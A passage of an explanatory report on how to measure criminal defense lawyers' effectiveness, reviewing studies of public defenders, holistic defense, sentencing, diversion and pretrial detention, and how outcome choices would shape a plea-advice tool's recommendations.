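| Guilty plea | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21 points | +14 points |

Defendants assigned to the public defender were much less likely to get a life sentence, which in Pennsylvania means no chance of parole. Someone who saw only the first row would miss this and conclude that the lawyer made no difference.

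The raw gaps also understate the lawyers' effect, because many defendants changed lawyers after the assignment. Some hired their own, and the public defender had to give up others because of conflicts of interest, such as having once represented a witness. The office then took replacement cases from the other group. By the formal arraignment, a later hearing, 59.2% of the defendants assigned to the public defender had one, as did 15.5% of the others. Being assigned to the public defender in the clerk's log therefore raised a defendant's chance of having one by about 44 percentage points, rather than 100.

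If the log affected results only through the lawyer, the whole 6.7-point difference in life sentences must come from the 44 in every 100 defendants whose lawyer depended on the log. The corrected effect on those defendants is 6.7 ÷ 0.44, or about 15 points. For guilt on any charge, the same correction gives 0.9 ÷ 0.44, or about 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

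The preferred estimates make the same correction and also adjust for the defendant's age, race, gender, charges and record. In these estimates, having a public defender lowered the murder conviction rate by 11 percentage points, a 19% drop from the other group's rate of 56.5%. Life sentences fell by 62% and expected time in prison by 24%. Anderson and Heaton calculated expected time from national records of how long prisoners actually serve. For example, a 23-year-old with a 30-year sentence could expect to serve about 16 years.

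These three figures are not equally reliable. Without the adjustments, the effect on murder convictions is only 5 percentage points and could easily be due to chance. With them, it is statistically significant by the usual test, but Anderson and Heaton note that it would fail a stricter test that accounts for the number of outcomes they examined. The effect on life sentences is large in every version, including one that compares only codefendants in the same case. It is the best single figure to take from this study, although the murder conviction rate is closer to what people usually mean by winning.

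The last column of the table shows what earlier researchers would probably have found using ordinary regression, which compares defendants by the lawyer they ended up with and adjusts for recorded differences between them. This method gives almost no effect on murder convictions and less than a third of the effect on life sentences, probably because defendants who switched lawyers differed from those who didn't. Defendants with weapons charges, for example, were less likely to keep their public defender, and other differences were probably never recorded in the court files.

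### How the public defenders did it

Public defenders' clients pleaded guilty about 21 percentage points more often than appointed lawyers' clients. Anderson and Heaton think the public defenders persuaded more clients to accept lesser charges and so avoid a murder conviction and a life sentence. Appointed lawyers took more cases to trial, and about as many of their clients were convicted of something, more of them without a plea deal.

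But the public defenders also won more full acquittals. In 89 cases with two defendants, one assigned to the public defender and the other to an appointed lawyer, 25 of the public defender's clients were fully acquitted, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients. In the table, among defendants who did not plead guilty, about 66% of those assigned to the public defender were eventually found guilty of at least one charge, compared with 72% of the others. The public defenders may have been better in court or better at choosing which cases to take there, and we can't tell which from the data.

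To find out why the results differed so much, the researchers interviewed 20 judges, public defenders and appointed lawyers. Pay explained much of the difference. An appointed lawyer got $1,333 for a case that ended before trial and $2,000 for one that went to trial, plus up to $400 for each further day in court. The fee for preparation was the same whether the lawyer spent ten hours on it or two hundred, so appointed lawyers earned more by going to trial but not by preparing more. Public defenders had salaries, worked in pairs and had their own investigators. An appointed lawyer usually worked alone and had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert. One described "defense lawyer syndrome", in which lawyers come to believe that their case is much stronger than it is, a mistake that a colleague who read the file might have pointed out.

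Some appointed lawyers criticized the public defenders for repeatedly visiting clients to talk them into pleading guilty, and one said he generally took a client's wish for a trial at face value. A court record can't show whether a client who pleaded guilty understood the risk or just gave in. A shorter sentence is good evidence that the advice was sound, but some of these clients may have wanted a trial more than a shorter sentence.

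The size of the effects may be specific to Philadelphia. The study covered one crime in one city over a period that ended in 2005, and the city's fees were so low that Stephen Bright of the Southern Center for Human Rights called them "outrageous even by Southern standards". The gap is probably smaller where appointed lawyers get decent pay. The article discloses that Anderson worked for a different unit of the Defender Association from 1996 to 2004. That is a reason to examine the method closely, but the clerk's log is hard to dispute.

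### Codefendants in San Francisco

Shem-Tov's *Make or Buy?* (2022) uses another way to compare similar defendants, by comparing codefendants in San Francisco. The city's public defender represents most people who cannot pay for a lawyer but takes only one of several codefendants, so the others usually get appointed counsel. Codefendants face much the same evidence and, in about 95% of cases, start before the same judge, so comparing them within each case removes many of the differences that bias other studies.

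The sample covers 7,164 defendants from 2006 to 2016, facing all kinds of charges. Of these, 61% were convicted and 8% went to prison. Having a public defender lowered the chance of conviction by 3.9 percentage points, or 6.4%, and the chance of prison by 1.8 percentage points, or 22%. It had no clear effect on county jail sentences, which are shorter. California Policy Lab's *Are Public Defenders Better at Indigent Defense than Court-Appointed Attorneys?*, a brief on the same research, adds that the differences were larger in more serious cases and for people with longer criminal records.

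The design has a weak point because a public defender, not a clerk with a log, decides who gets which lawyer. The defender has about an hour before the first hearing to read the police reports, talk to the defendants and pick one. Jeff Adachi, who ran the office at the time, told Shem-Tov that it tried to take the person in the most trouble. Representatives of the bar association, which manages the appointed lawyers, suspected that the office took the cases that were easiest to win. The records support neither account, since the defendants the office chose had similar charges, criminal histories, ages and races to those it left. But the defender could learn in that hour that one defendant has a good alibi, which would not show up in the data.

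Codefendants can also affect each other's results. Shem-Tov points out that if the public defender gets evidence from a search thrown out, everyone in the case may benefit, and the comparison will then understate the lawyer's effect. The comparison could also overstate it, if the public defender's client gets a good deal by agreeing to testify against the others. Group cases cover only about 15% of San Francisco defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, and both kinds of lawyer are relatively well funded there.

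Shem-Tov contrasts the San Francisco conviction result with Philadelphia, where a public defender "has no effect on the probability of conviction". Anderson and Heaton's summary of the Philadelphia results begins with a 19% drop in murder convictions. Both descriptions are accurate, because Shem-Tov refers to conviction on any charge, and Anderson and Heaton refer to conviction for murder. The estimated effects on conviction for any charge are nearly the same, at 3.9 percentage points in San Francisco and 3.7 in Philadelphia. But the margin of error is about 2 points in San Francisco and 9 in Philadelphia, so only the San Francisco estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

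### What the pooled studies show

*Indigent Injustice* (Duhart Clarke, Zottola and colleagues, 2024), the largest summary of this research, combined 41 American studies covering more than 2.4 million cases. Public defenders' clients had 0.63 times the odds of conviction that clients of appointed counsel had. Odds are the chance of conviction divided by the chance of avoiding it, so if 70% of appointed counsel's clients are convicted, their odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 0.63 gives odds of 1.47, which corresponds to a conviction rate of about 60% for public defenders' clients.

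Results here also depend on which outcome is measured. The same review found no significant difference between public defenders and appointed counsel in dismissals or in reductions to a lesser charge. Both estimates favored public defenders, but each came from only six studies and had a wide margin of error, so the lack of a significant difference most likely reflects a shortage of data. A review described by the Council on Criminal Justice (2023) linked pretrial detention to more severe case outcomes, with charge reduction as the only exception.

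In a review by Duhart Clarke and colleagues, people with public defenders or appointed counsel did worse on almost every outcome than people who hired their own lawyers. They had 1.34 times the odds of conviction, 0.74 times the odds of a dismissal and 0.44 times the odds of an acquittal. The researchers blame bias against poor defendants more than poor lawyering, because public defenders and appointed counsel had fairly similar results. But similar results do not show this, since both kinds of lawyer often work with too little money, which could hurt their clients equally. Selection bias may also explain part of the gap, because the review could not adjust for the seriousness of the charge.

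Nearly all the variation in the review's conviction results came from real differences between the studies, not from chance, so the pooled figure may not describe any actual courthouse. Researchers also defined some outcomes so differently that the review had to leave studies out. A low overall conviction rate is also weak evidence of skill at trial. Cornwell, who examined 314 felony jury trials in four urban areas, points out that earlier comparisons mostly reflect plea bargains and argues that a lack of resources may hurt public defenders most in front of a jury.

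### What a tool would learn from each measure

Developers might train a plea-advice tool by giving it one point whenever a client avoids conviction on every charge. In a hypothetical case, a client faces a murder charge that carries a life sentence, the prosecutor offers six years for manslaughter, and the chance of a full acquittal at trial is 5%. The plea earns nothing, because it is a conviction. A trial earns 0.05 points on average, so the tool recommends a trial. It would do the same if the chance were 1%, because its score doesn't depend on the length of the sentence. Philadelphia's fees encouraged the same mistake, and a tool could make it in every case in the office.

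Scoring only the top charge produces the opposite error. Suppose the client is innocent and has a 90% chance of acquittal. The manslaughter plea now earns a guaranteed point, while a trial earns 0.9 on average, so the tool recommends that an innocent person plead guilty and go to prison for six years. It would recommend any plea below the top charge, even one with nearly the same sentence. A prosecutor who wants a theft conviction could easily exploit this by charging robbery and offering a plea to theft, which the tool would count as a win.

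A tool scored on the number of guilty counts would bargain away charges that don't matter. Judges often let the sentences for several counts run at the same time, and then dropping the smaller counts doesn't shorten the total sentence. The tool would also choose one count of robbery over three counts of petty theft. Ordinary regression on the Philadelphia data would even have supported this scoring, since it showed a clear drop in the number of guilty counts but not in murder convictions.

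Dismissals are a better target in one respect, because a client nearly always welcomes one. But a dismissal score gives no credit for reducing a sentence. Suppose a tool that optimizes this score decides where an office sends its only investigator this week. Ten hours on a shoplifting case would raise the chance of dismissal from 30% to 50%. Ten hours on a murder case would not get it dismissed but might turn up evidence that reduces a life sentence to 20 years. The tool would send the investigator to the shoplifting case. A private lawyer judged by the same score could refuse the murder case, and a vendor could sell mainly to offices that handle minor charges. Random assignment prevents lawyers and vendors from choosing cases this way, and Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026), in *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, rely on something close to it when they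 use dismissals to score individual lawyers in Texas.

The tool's advice on going to trial depends on whether developers measure acquittals per trial or per client. If they optimize the share of trials won, the tool will steer every doubtful case toward a plea and save trials for near-certain wins, because one acquittal in one trial would count as a perfect record. If they optimize the number of acquittals per 100 clients, the tool will push for trials, as the murder example shows.

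Every version also misses help that doesn't change the verdict. In 2015 and 2016, Philadelphia's public defender began letting felony clients keep the same lawyer when a trial was postponed, instead of giving them whichever lawyer was in the courtroom on the new date. Abrams and Goonetilleke found no evidence that this lowered the chance of conviction. They had no data on how defendants felt about the change, but clients elsewhere have ranked communication as their top priority, and it is easier to talk to a lawyer one has already met. An office that judged the change by convictions alone might have canceled it.

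### When a conviction rate is the right measure

For some clients, avoiding a conviction matters more than anything else in the case. Shem-Tov (2019), an earlier version of the San Francisco study, cites research showing that a felony conviction or time behind bars can reduce earnings, employment and education. Duhart Clarke and colleagues list trouble finding housing as another consequence. For someone charged with a minor offense who will not go to jail either way, the criminal record may be most of the punishment.

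The case for this measure is stronger still when the client is innocent. A manslaughter conviction instead of a murder conviction is a good result for someone who killed in a fight, but a disaster for someone who was at home asleep. Shem-Tov opens with a 1932 passage by Justice George Sutherland, who warned that an innocent defendant without a lawyer may face conviction because "he does not know how to establish his innocence". A tool that finds the store video with the right time stamp helps to establish it, and the correct way to score that tool is by whether the client is convicted of any charge. Sentence length would be a poor substitute, because it would treat a short sentence for an innocent person as a near success.

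The most informative definition also depends on the kind of case. Among San Francisco's codefendants, 61% were convicted of something and only 8% went to prison, so conviction on any charge measured a risk that most of them faced. Four in five of Philadelphia's murder defendants were convicted of something whichever lawyer they had, so the charge they were convicted of was more informative. An office testing a tool should therefore record the most serious charge filed and the most serious charge of conviction for every client, instead of a single yes or no. It should also record, before the case ends, whether the client wants to be cleared or wants the best available deal, because otherwise nobody can tell from the file whether a plea to manslaughter was a good result.

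## Sentence length, time in custody and consequences outside the sentence

A conviction rate counts a week in jail and a life sentence as the same result. Measuring time behind bars captures the difference. In *An Empirical Study of Public Defender Effectiveness* (2005), Hoffman, a Denver trial judge, and the economists Rubin and Shepherd argue that this measure should outrank every other measure of a defense lawyer's work. In their view, defendants care most about how long they will be locked up, if at all. Earlier researchers had compared lawyers by how soon they met their clients, how many motions they filed or how often they won dismissals, but had rarely looked at sentences.

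They took this as obvious and did not ask any defendants. The interviews with convicted men in Baltimore, Detroit and Phoenix suggest that fair treatment matters to people too. Still, the claim is hard to dispute for someone who faces 20 years. The measure also corrects some of the errors that conviction rates produce. A tool that minimized expected time in prison would choose six years for manslaughter over a 95% risk of a life sentence, and it would give no credit for a plea to a lesser charge that carried the same sentence. Lawyers also seem to influence custody more than convictions. In both Philadelphia and San Francisco, public defenders reduced imprisonment by a larger percentage than convictions.

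### Turning a sentence into a number

Hoffman and his coauthors could follow 3,777 of the 5,224 felony cases that prosecutors filed in Denver in 2002. They scored dismissals, acquittals and probation without jail as zero, and probation with jail as the jail time. They counted a halfway house sentence as 120 days, the usual length of the live-in phase, and a life sentence as 110 years. Their data did not show whether a defendant would serve multiple sentences at once or one after another, so they added the sentences together and capped the total at 110 years.

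Changing these choices would change the advice of a tool trained on the numbers. For example, a client might face a 10% chance of a life sentence and no other risk. If life counts as 110 years, the expected sentence is 11 years, and the tool will recommend any plea offer below that. If life counts as the 40 years that the client can expect to live, the expected sentence is 4 years, and the tool will advise against a five-year offer that it would have recommended under the 110-year figure.

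Ordinary sentences are ambiguous as well. Suppose a man spends two months in jail before his case ends. The judge sentences him to five years but suspends four of them, so he serves those four only if he violates his probation. People in his state serve about two-thirds of their terms, and the two months he has already served count toward his sentence.

| What the office counts | Months |
|---|---|
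| Full sentence | 60 |
| Part the judge did not suspend | 12 |
| Expected time served | 8 |
| Time still to serve | 6 |

The last figure matters most to the man when he decides whether to accept the deal, because he cannot get the first two months back. The eight months are a better measure of how much time he loses to the case. Neither figure includes the four suspended years, which he could still have to serve. *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (Humphries, Ouss and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the people convicted of felonies in Virginia but not sentenced to jail or prison stayed out of custody for the next seven years. The rest ended up in custody for a new crime or for violating probation. Scoring probation as zero therefore understates the time in custody that it eventually leads to.

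A measure based only on sentences also misses time spent in jail before a case ends. Someone jailed for two months before the prosecutor dropped the case would score zero.

### Why the Denver gap is hard to interpret

The Denver study compared sentence reductions, calculated by subtracting each defendant's actual sentence from the longest sentence possible on the original charges. The reduction was 4.7 years larger for clients of retained counsel than for public defenders' clients. After adjustment for the most serious charge, the gap is 2.4 years in the regression table, although the article's conclusion gives it as more than three. Also adjusting for the number of charges reduces the gap to 1.1 years.

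The gap represents extra years of imprisonment for public defenders' clients, as the article describes it, only if both groups faced the same maximum. A man who faces 30 years and gets two has a reduction of 28 years, while a man who faces 10 years and gets probation has a reduction of only 10, even though he did better. Retained counsel in Denver handled more of the most serious cases, so they had more room for large reductions. A tool scored on the size of its reductions would look best where prosecutors habitually overcharge.

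Hoffman and colleagues also had no data on prior convictions or on who was in jail awaiting trial. They suspected selection bias, with public defenders getting more of the clients who knew they were guilty. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which lawyers are better, but their argument for measuring custody does not depend on it.

### Holistic defense in the Bronx

Much better evidence comes from the Bronx, where two defender offices with different methods work in the same courthouse. The Bronx Defenders practice holistic defense, in which a team of criminal, immigration, family and housing lawyers and social workers represents each client. The team tries to deal with problems such as addiction or a threatened eviction as well as the charge. The Legal Aid Society is larger and older and takes a more traditional approach.

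Anderson, Buenaventura and Heaton (2018), in *The Effects of Holistic Defense on Criminal Justice Outcomes*, compared the two offices across 587,487 cases from 2000 to 2007 and 2012 to 2014. Two of them also wrote the Philadelphia murder study, which used a similar method. Each court shift had one main office that took new clients, so a defendant's lawyer depended largely on the day of the first hearing. The Bronx Defenders represented 35.8% of defendants on days when they had a shift, compared with 1.4% on other days. Because the schedule changed several times, the researchers could separate the effect of the lawyer from the effect of other differences between days, such as weekend arrests.

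| Result | Legal Aid clients | Estimated effect of the Bronx Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted | 74.4% | +0.3 points (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Charge reduced | 51.4% | +1.4 points |
| Sentenced to jail or prison | 25.4% | −3.9 points |
| Average sentence, counting zeros | 40.2 days | −9.5 days |

The chance of a custodial sentence fell by about 16% and the average sentence length by 24%, while convictions did not change. The estimate for custodial sentences is more precise, with a margin of error that puts the drop between roughly 3 and 5 percentage points. The drop in sentence length could be anywhere from about 2 to 17 days.

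The Bronx Defenders handled 114,856 of these cases, and 9.47 days for each comes to nearly 1.1 million days of sentences avoided. People from the Bronx serve about two-thirds of their terms, so clients avoided about 725,000 days in custody, or about 2,000 years.

Anderson and colleagues think the office succeeded mainly by giving prosecutors and judges better information. A social worker might learn that a client has lost his job and started drug treatment, and the lawyer can then explain why jail would do more harm than good. Consistent with this explanation, average sentences fell by 63% in drug cases and 72% in theft cases but did not clearly change for assault or weapons charges. If this explanation is right, an AI tool that only searches case law would not provide the kind of information that helped these clients.

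The advantage had disappeared by the 2012–2014 cases, when the two offices' clients were equally likely to get a custodial sentence. By then, Legal Aid had hired more social workers and moved its civil lawyers into the same building as its criminal lawyers, and the Bronx Defenders had taken on many more cases. The data can't show whether Legal Aid improved or the Bronx Defenders got worse. The total of 1.1 million days comes from applying a single average effect to the whole period, but most of the benefit probably came before 2008.

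An ordinary regression on the same data gives the opposite result. In it, the Bronx Defenders appear to have raised the chance of a custodial sentence by 1.4 percentage points and lengthened the average sentence by 5.8 days, probably because their cases were harder in ways the records don't capture. A city that relied on this regression might have cut funding for the better office.

### Later arrests

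Shorter sentences did not lead to more arrests in the Bronx, even though they put people back on the street sooner. Defendants averaged 5.75 new arrests in the ten years after their first hearing. The estimate for the Bronx Defenders' clients is 3.6% lower, a difference not distinguishable from zero, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 3%. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Roach and Schanzenbach, which implies that sentences 25% shorter would raise reoffending by about 13% within three years.

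The result is reassuring about public safety but disappointing for advocates who expected help with addiction and housing to keep clients out of trouble. The help may have been too little to change much. The office's immigration lawyers may also have prevented deportations, which would have left more of its clients in New York, where the police could arrest them.

That explanation can't be tested with these data, which don't cover immigration status, housing or jobs. The study therefore measures holistic defense by the results that traditional offices also pursue and leaves out much of what the extra staff are there to achieve. One Bronx judge worried in an interview that the Defenders could get caught up in the rest of a client's life and lose sight of the criminal case. The sentencing results don't support that worry, but they don't measure how much the work outside the criminal case achieved.

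### Averages that leave out people who avoided prison

The Bronx average sentence counts everyone, including the three-quarters of Legal Aid clients who got no jail time. Many published averages cover only people who went to jail or prison, and these can rise when a lawyer keeps more clients out of custody.

Suppose 60 of an office's 100 clients avoid custody, 20 get one month in jail and 20 get 24 months in prison. The average sentence among the 40 in custody is 12.5 months. The office then adopts a tool that finds treatment programs, and the judge puts all 20 of the one-month clients on probation instead. Only the 24-month sentences remain, so the average among clients in custody nearly doubles to 24 months, although 20 clients are better off and nobody is worse off. The average for all 100 clients correctly falls, from 5 months to 4.8.

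The distortion appears in real data too. The Bronx figures imply that the average among people who went to jail or prison fell from about 158 days to 143, a drop of 10%, compared with 24% across all defendants. Hoffman and his coauthors point to a 1999 Bureau of Justice Statistics report that found slightly better results for publicly paid lawyers than for retained counsel, but only among incarcerated defendants. Publicly paid lawyers also had a substantially higher share of clients who were incarcerated. If many of those extra clients had short sentences, they would have lowered the average and made the lawyers' results look better.

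A tool optimized to lower this average would not be rewarded for keeping a shoplifter out of jail for a week, because every extra one-week sentence would improve its score.

### Small risks of very long sentences

An average that includes everyone can still hide the result a client fears most. Suppose a client can plead guilty and serve three years, or go to trial with a 60% chance of acquittal, a 35% chance of two years on a lesser charge and a 5% chance of 40 years on the top charge. The expected sentence at trial is 0.35 × 2 + 0.05 × 40 = 2.7 years, so a tool that minimizes expected time recommends trial. One in 20 clients who follow that advice will get 40 years. Some people would knowingly take that risk, especially if they were innocent, but a client who hears only that trial is "a few months better" hasn't knowingly accepted it.

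An office could easily miss the problem when it tests the tool. If 20 such clients went to trial, there would be a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them got the 40-year sentence. The office would then typically see an average of about nine months instead of three years and conclude that the tool was very successful.

Effects on long sentences are hard to measure even with very large samples. Anderson and colleagues separately analyzed the 54,486 Bronx defendants whose charges and records pointed to more than six months in custody. The Bronx Defenders seemed to reduce their sentences by 123 days, from an average of 365, but the margin of error was so wide that the true effect could have been zero. A more practical safeguard is for the tool to show the chance of serving more than, say, ten years next to the average, so that the client can weigh both.

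### Short sentences that cost more than prison

José Padilla had lived legally in the United States for more than 40 years and had served in the Vietnam War when police in Kentucky arrested him in 2001 for transporting marijuana. The UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* recounts that his lawyer assured him he had lived in the country too long for a guilty plea to put his immigration status at risk. He pleaded guilty, and the conviction made his deportation almost automatic.

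In *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two for Padilla, holding that the Constitution requires defense lawyers to tell noncitizen clients whether a plea carries a risk of deportation. The advice must be correct if the law is clear, and if it is unclear, the lawyer must at least warn that there may be a risk. The majority recognized that deportation can be the most important part of the penalty. SCOTUSblog's *Padilla v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* notes that the ruling did not automatically undo Padilla's plea, because the Court left open whether the bad advice had made a difference in his case.

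Deportation may depend on details of the sentence that a measure of time in custody doesn't capture. Under federal immigration law, a theft conviction with a sentence of at least one year is an "aggravated felony", even if the sentence is suspended, and this makes deportation very hard to avoid. Suppose a green card holder charged with theft is offered either a one-year sentence, fully suspended, or 90 days in jail. A tool that minimizes custody will choose the suspended sentence because it involves no jail time, and the client will probably lose the right to live in the country. With the 90 days, someone who has been a legal resident for many years and has no other record can usually stay. A lawyer who knew the rule would ask for a suspended sentence of 364 days, which is better for the client than either offer and requires almost no concession from the prosecutor.

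Careers raise similar problems. A nurse who has forged a prescription might choose between a conviction with a fine and a diversion program that ends in dismissal after a year of supervision. Neither option involves jail, so both get the same custody score. If the tool breaks the tie by picking the option with less supervision, it will choose the fine, and she may lose her license. But if she is not a citizen, diversion may not protect her from deportation. When a program requires a guilty plea, immigration law generally treats the case as a conviction even after the dismissal.

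A client sometimes needs the option that looks worse on every official measure. Anderson and colleagues describe a mother who could avoid a conviction by entering residential drug treatment but would have nobody to look after her child. She might reasonably prefer the conviction and a fine.

### What a criminal record does apart from prison

In Denver, courts convicted 2,376 of the 3,777 defendants and incarcerated 887. The 1,489 people who were convicted but not incarcerated therefore got the same score of zero as the 1,401 who avoided conviction. Whether that is a serious flaw depends on how much harm a criminal record does by itself, which is hard to measure because a conviction often comes with prison.

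Mueller-Smith and Schnepel (2020), in *Diversion in the Criminal Justice System*, studied two abrupt changes in how courts in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, treated people on a first felony charge. A new penal code in September 1994 cut diversion by 24 percentage points for certain drug and property offenses. In November 2007, voters unexpectedly rejected a plan to expand the jail, and diversion of low-risk defendants immediately rose by 18 percentage points. People charged just before and just after each date were otherwise similar, so differences in their later lives probably came from diversion.

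In both 1994 and 2007, diversion roughly halved the share of people with a new conviction in the next ten years. Averaged over the two changes, people who got diversion had earnings in about 20 of the next 40 quarters, compared with 14 for people who did not. Most of the evidence on jobs comes from the 1994 change. The 2007 estimates are nearly as large but too uncertain to support a conclusion on their own.

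Less time in prison does not explain these gains. In 1994, the people whose case outcomes the change affected got probation either way. In 2007, many of those who missed out on diversion got jail or prison sentences, but within 19 weeks their total time in custody had evened out with that of the people who got diversion. Comparing only the sentences imposed would have shown a large difference in punishment.

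Two other findings suggest that the record was responsible. Most of the added employment was in fields that rarely hire people with felony convictions, such as health care, education, finance and retail, and much less was in construction or restaurants. And when Mueller-Smith and Schnepel repeated the analysis for people who already had a felony record, the benefits disappeared. Another possible explanation is that diverted defendants knew a new offense could revive the old case, which gave them an extra reason to stay out of trouble. But that threat lasted about three years on average, and the gains were still growing after ten.

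The Virginia study by Humphries and colleagues separates the effects of the record from those of prison more directly. It covers 183,381 felony cases and relies on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random. Some judges convict more often than others but send people to prison at about the same rate, so the assignment can determine whether a defendant's case ends in dismissal or in a conviction without custody. Conviction raised the chance of a new felony charge within a year from about 16% to 26%, and within seven years from about 49% to 73%. Compared with conviction alone, custody reduced new charges in the first year, when many people were still locked up, and had no clear effect after that.

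The seven-year increase of 24 points could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 43. The researchers found that one of their method's assumptions did not hold exactly, but they argue that the error is too small to change the conclusion. A second method gave similar results. They could not tell whether people with a record commit more crimes, perhaps because they can't find work, or whether prosecutors and judges treat them more harshly the next time. Either explanation gives a defendant who wants to stay out of court a reason to avoid the conviction.

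Custody still matters despite these findings, because prison seems to set people back in ways that the number of days does not measure. *Revisiting the Lasting Impacts of Incarceration* (Humphries, Macaire and colleagues, 2025), by many of the same researchers, reports that Virginians who had been locked up were about 12% less likely to own a home seven years after sentencing and 18% less likely to own a car. Their college enrollment was also 15% lower. The paper found no lasting effect on employment or reoffending.

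Some evidence also suggests that a lighter record does not always help. *The Labor Market Impacts of Reducing Felony Convictions* (Agan, Garin and Koustas, 2024) studied San Joaquin County, California, where agencies reduced old felonies to misdemeanors without waiting for people to ask. On average, the reductions did not improve their employment, though the Becker Friedman Institute's summary mentions possible gains for people whose conviction was less than four years old. People in the study still had a misdemeanor on their record, and many had already spent years shut out of better jobs. The Texas defendants, by contrast, got no felony conviction unless they failed to complete the program.

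A defense tool gives its advice before the plea, when the client can still avoid a criminal record. If its score treats a dismissal and a conviction with probation as equal, finding a diversion program that leads to dismissal won't improve the score.

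## Release before trial

A defense office can quickly measure a new tool's effect on release before trial, because release comes within days of an arrest and jail records show when each person left. Long-term effects take much longer to measure, since a criminal record can hold someone back for decades. Researchers can also run experiments on release. Up to half of U.S. counties provide no defense lawyer at the bail hearing, so one of these counties can send lawyers on some days and not others and compare the results.

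"Release" can mean the judge's order, sometimes with conditions such as a curfew or drug tests, or the client actually leaving jail. A judge may set bail that the client can't pay, or order the release of someone who stays in jail on a hold from an older case. A tool can therefore improve the orders clients receive without getting many more of them out of jail.

### How detention leads to convictions

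People jailed before trial can lose their jobs and homes, and they can do little to help a lawyer find witnesses. Some plead guilty because that is the quickest way to get out. Detained defendants are convicted more often than released ones, but some of the difference is selection bias, because judges tend to detain people with longer records and stronger evidence against them.

Several studies get around this problem much as the Virginia felony study did, by using the chance assignment of judges, in this case at the bail hearing. Suppose a strict judge detains 50 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one detains 30. If 53 of the strict judge's defendants are later convicted and 50 of the lenient judge's, then 20 extra detentions led to 3 extra convictions, so detention raised the chance of conviction by 3 ÷ 20, or 15 percentage points. The method works only if the bail judge has no other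 influence on the case.

Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2016) used this design in *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* and found that detention significantly raised the chance of conviction, mainly because more people pleaded guilty. In *The Heavy Costs of High Bail*, Gupta, Hansman and Frenchman (2016) studied judges in Philadelphia and Pittsburgh and estimated that money bail increased convictions by 12% and reoffending by 6% to 9%. Their estimate covers everyone assigned money bail, including those who paid and were released, so it doesn't isolate the effect of detention.

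*The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2016) examined 380,689 misdemeanor cases in Harris County, Texas. Courts convicted 79% of the defendants who were still in jail a week after the bail hearing and 56% of the rest. Adjusting for the charge, criminal record, neighborhood, signs of poverty and exact bail amount reduced the gap to 14 points. Detained people were 25% more likely to plead guilty and 43% more likely to get a jail sentence. Some of those sentences probably added no jail time, since prosecutors routinely offered detained people sentences of time already served.

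A second test compared people by the day of the week of their hearing. Friends and relatives find it easier to bring bail money on a weekend, so 44.2% of people with a Thursday hearing got out, compared with 40.6% of people with a Tuesday hearing, although the average bail was the same. The results were very similar to the adjusted ones.

Harris County later stopped requiring cash bail for most misdemeanors. According to APPR's *Pretrial Research Highlights in 2025*, guilty pleas fell from 68% of misdemeanor cases in 2015 to 24% in 2023, and dismissals rose from 31% to 74%. That fits the other evidence, but the pandemic disrupted the courts in those years, so the bail change may not explain the whole shift.

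### A public defender at the bail hearing

*The Impact of Defense Counsel at Bail Hearings* (Anwar, Bushway and Engberg, 2022) tested whether a lawyer could change the judge's decision in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. The county already had public defenders at bail hearings during business hours. In 2019, it hired two more, enough to cover about half of the night and weekend shifts. The researchers drew up two work schedules that alternated every two weeks, so whether a defendant arrested early on a Sunday got a lawyer depended on the date. The study compared 2,002 cases on shifts with a public defender to 2,089 on shifts without one.

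Judges there normally based their decision on the charge and a computer-generated risk score before seeing the defendant, who appeared by video to hear the decision. The public defender spoke to the client first and could tell the judge, for example, that the client had a job to get to or could stay somewhere away from the alleged victim. The risk tool never recommended money bail, but judges set it about half the time, and the lawyers could argue that the judge should follow the tool's recommendation.

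In the final version of the study, published by Anwar and colleagues in 2023, a public defender raised the share of defendants released without money bail by 21%, from 49% to about 60%. The share in jail after three days fell by 10%. That difference had disappeared by day 14, probably because defendants still jailed only for lack of bail money usually got a second hearing with a public defender within three days. The lawyers had no effect on missed preliminary hearings. The pandemic cut the study short before it could measure convictions.

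A rise in theft worried officials. Within six months, 5.5% of the defendants with a lawyer had a new arrest for felony theft, compared with 2% of the others. To weigh this against the benefit, Anwar and colleagues divided the average reduction in jail time, 0.29 days per defendant, by the 0.035 extra theft arrests per defendant. This gives 8.3 days of jail avoided for each extra theft arrest (8.5 in the published version). The program therefore does the public more harm than good only if one theft is worse than about eight days in jail. In a survey they cite, the typical respondent would spend just one day in jail to avoid a burglary, a more serious crime than most of these thefts. Nearly three-quarters of the new arrests were for shoplifting, which is a felony in Pennsylvania after two earlier theft convictions, whatever the item is worth.

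But this calculation covers the harm to victims and leaves out the harm to the client. A new felony charge can easily lead to more than eight days in jail, so if the lawyers caused the extra arrests, some clients may have ended up worse off.

There are reasons to doubt that providing lawyers led to more theft. The rise in total arrests was not statistically significant, and the researchers found the theft increase only after splitting arrests into narrower categories. It is also unclear how lawyers would have caused the increase. About 55% of defendants would have avoided jail even without a lawyer, and 30% were still in jail two weeks later with or without one. If the remaining 15% accounted for all the extra thefts, nearly one in four of them would have had to be arrested for theft because of about two more days of freedom. Anwar and colleagues suggest that paying bail or spending a night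 in jail may instead have scared defendants who had no lawyer away from crime.

### Smaller effects in Texas

*The Causal Impact of Counsel at First Appearance* (Naufal, Patterson and colleagues, 2025) reports a stricter experiment in two Texas counties that had no public defender office. For about a year, starting in 2020, private lawyers were scheduled to attend the daily bail hearings on randomly chosen days. The trial covered 5,246 hearings in Hays County and 2,988 in Potter County. The lawyers talked to each client by video for about nine minutes and represented them only at that hearing.

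The table compares days with and without lawyers. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be due to chance.

| Result | Hays, no lawyer | Hays, lawyer | Potter, no lawyer | Potter, lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail of $2,000 or less, or none | 47.7% | 51.5% | 31.1% | 38.3% |
| Release without money bail on every charge | 33.6% | 34.9%* | 13.0% | 15.6% |
| At least one release condition | 35.8% | 50.3% | 70.0% | 72.1%* |
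| Limits on movement or contact | 14.6% | 24.4% | 34.7% | 35.2%* |
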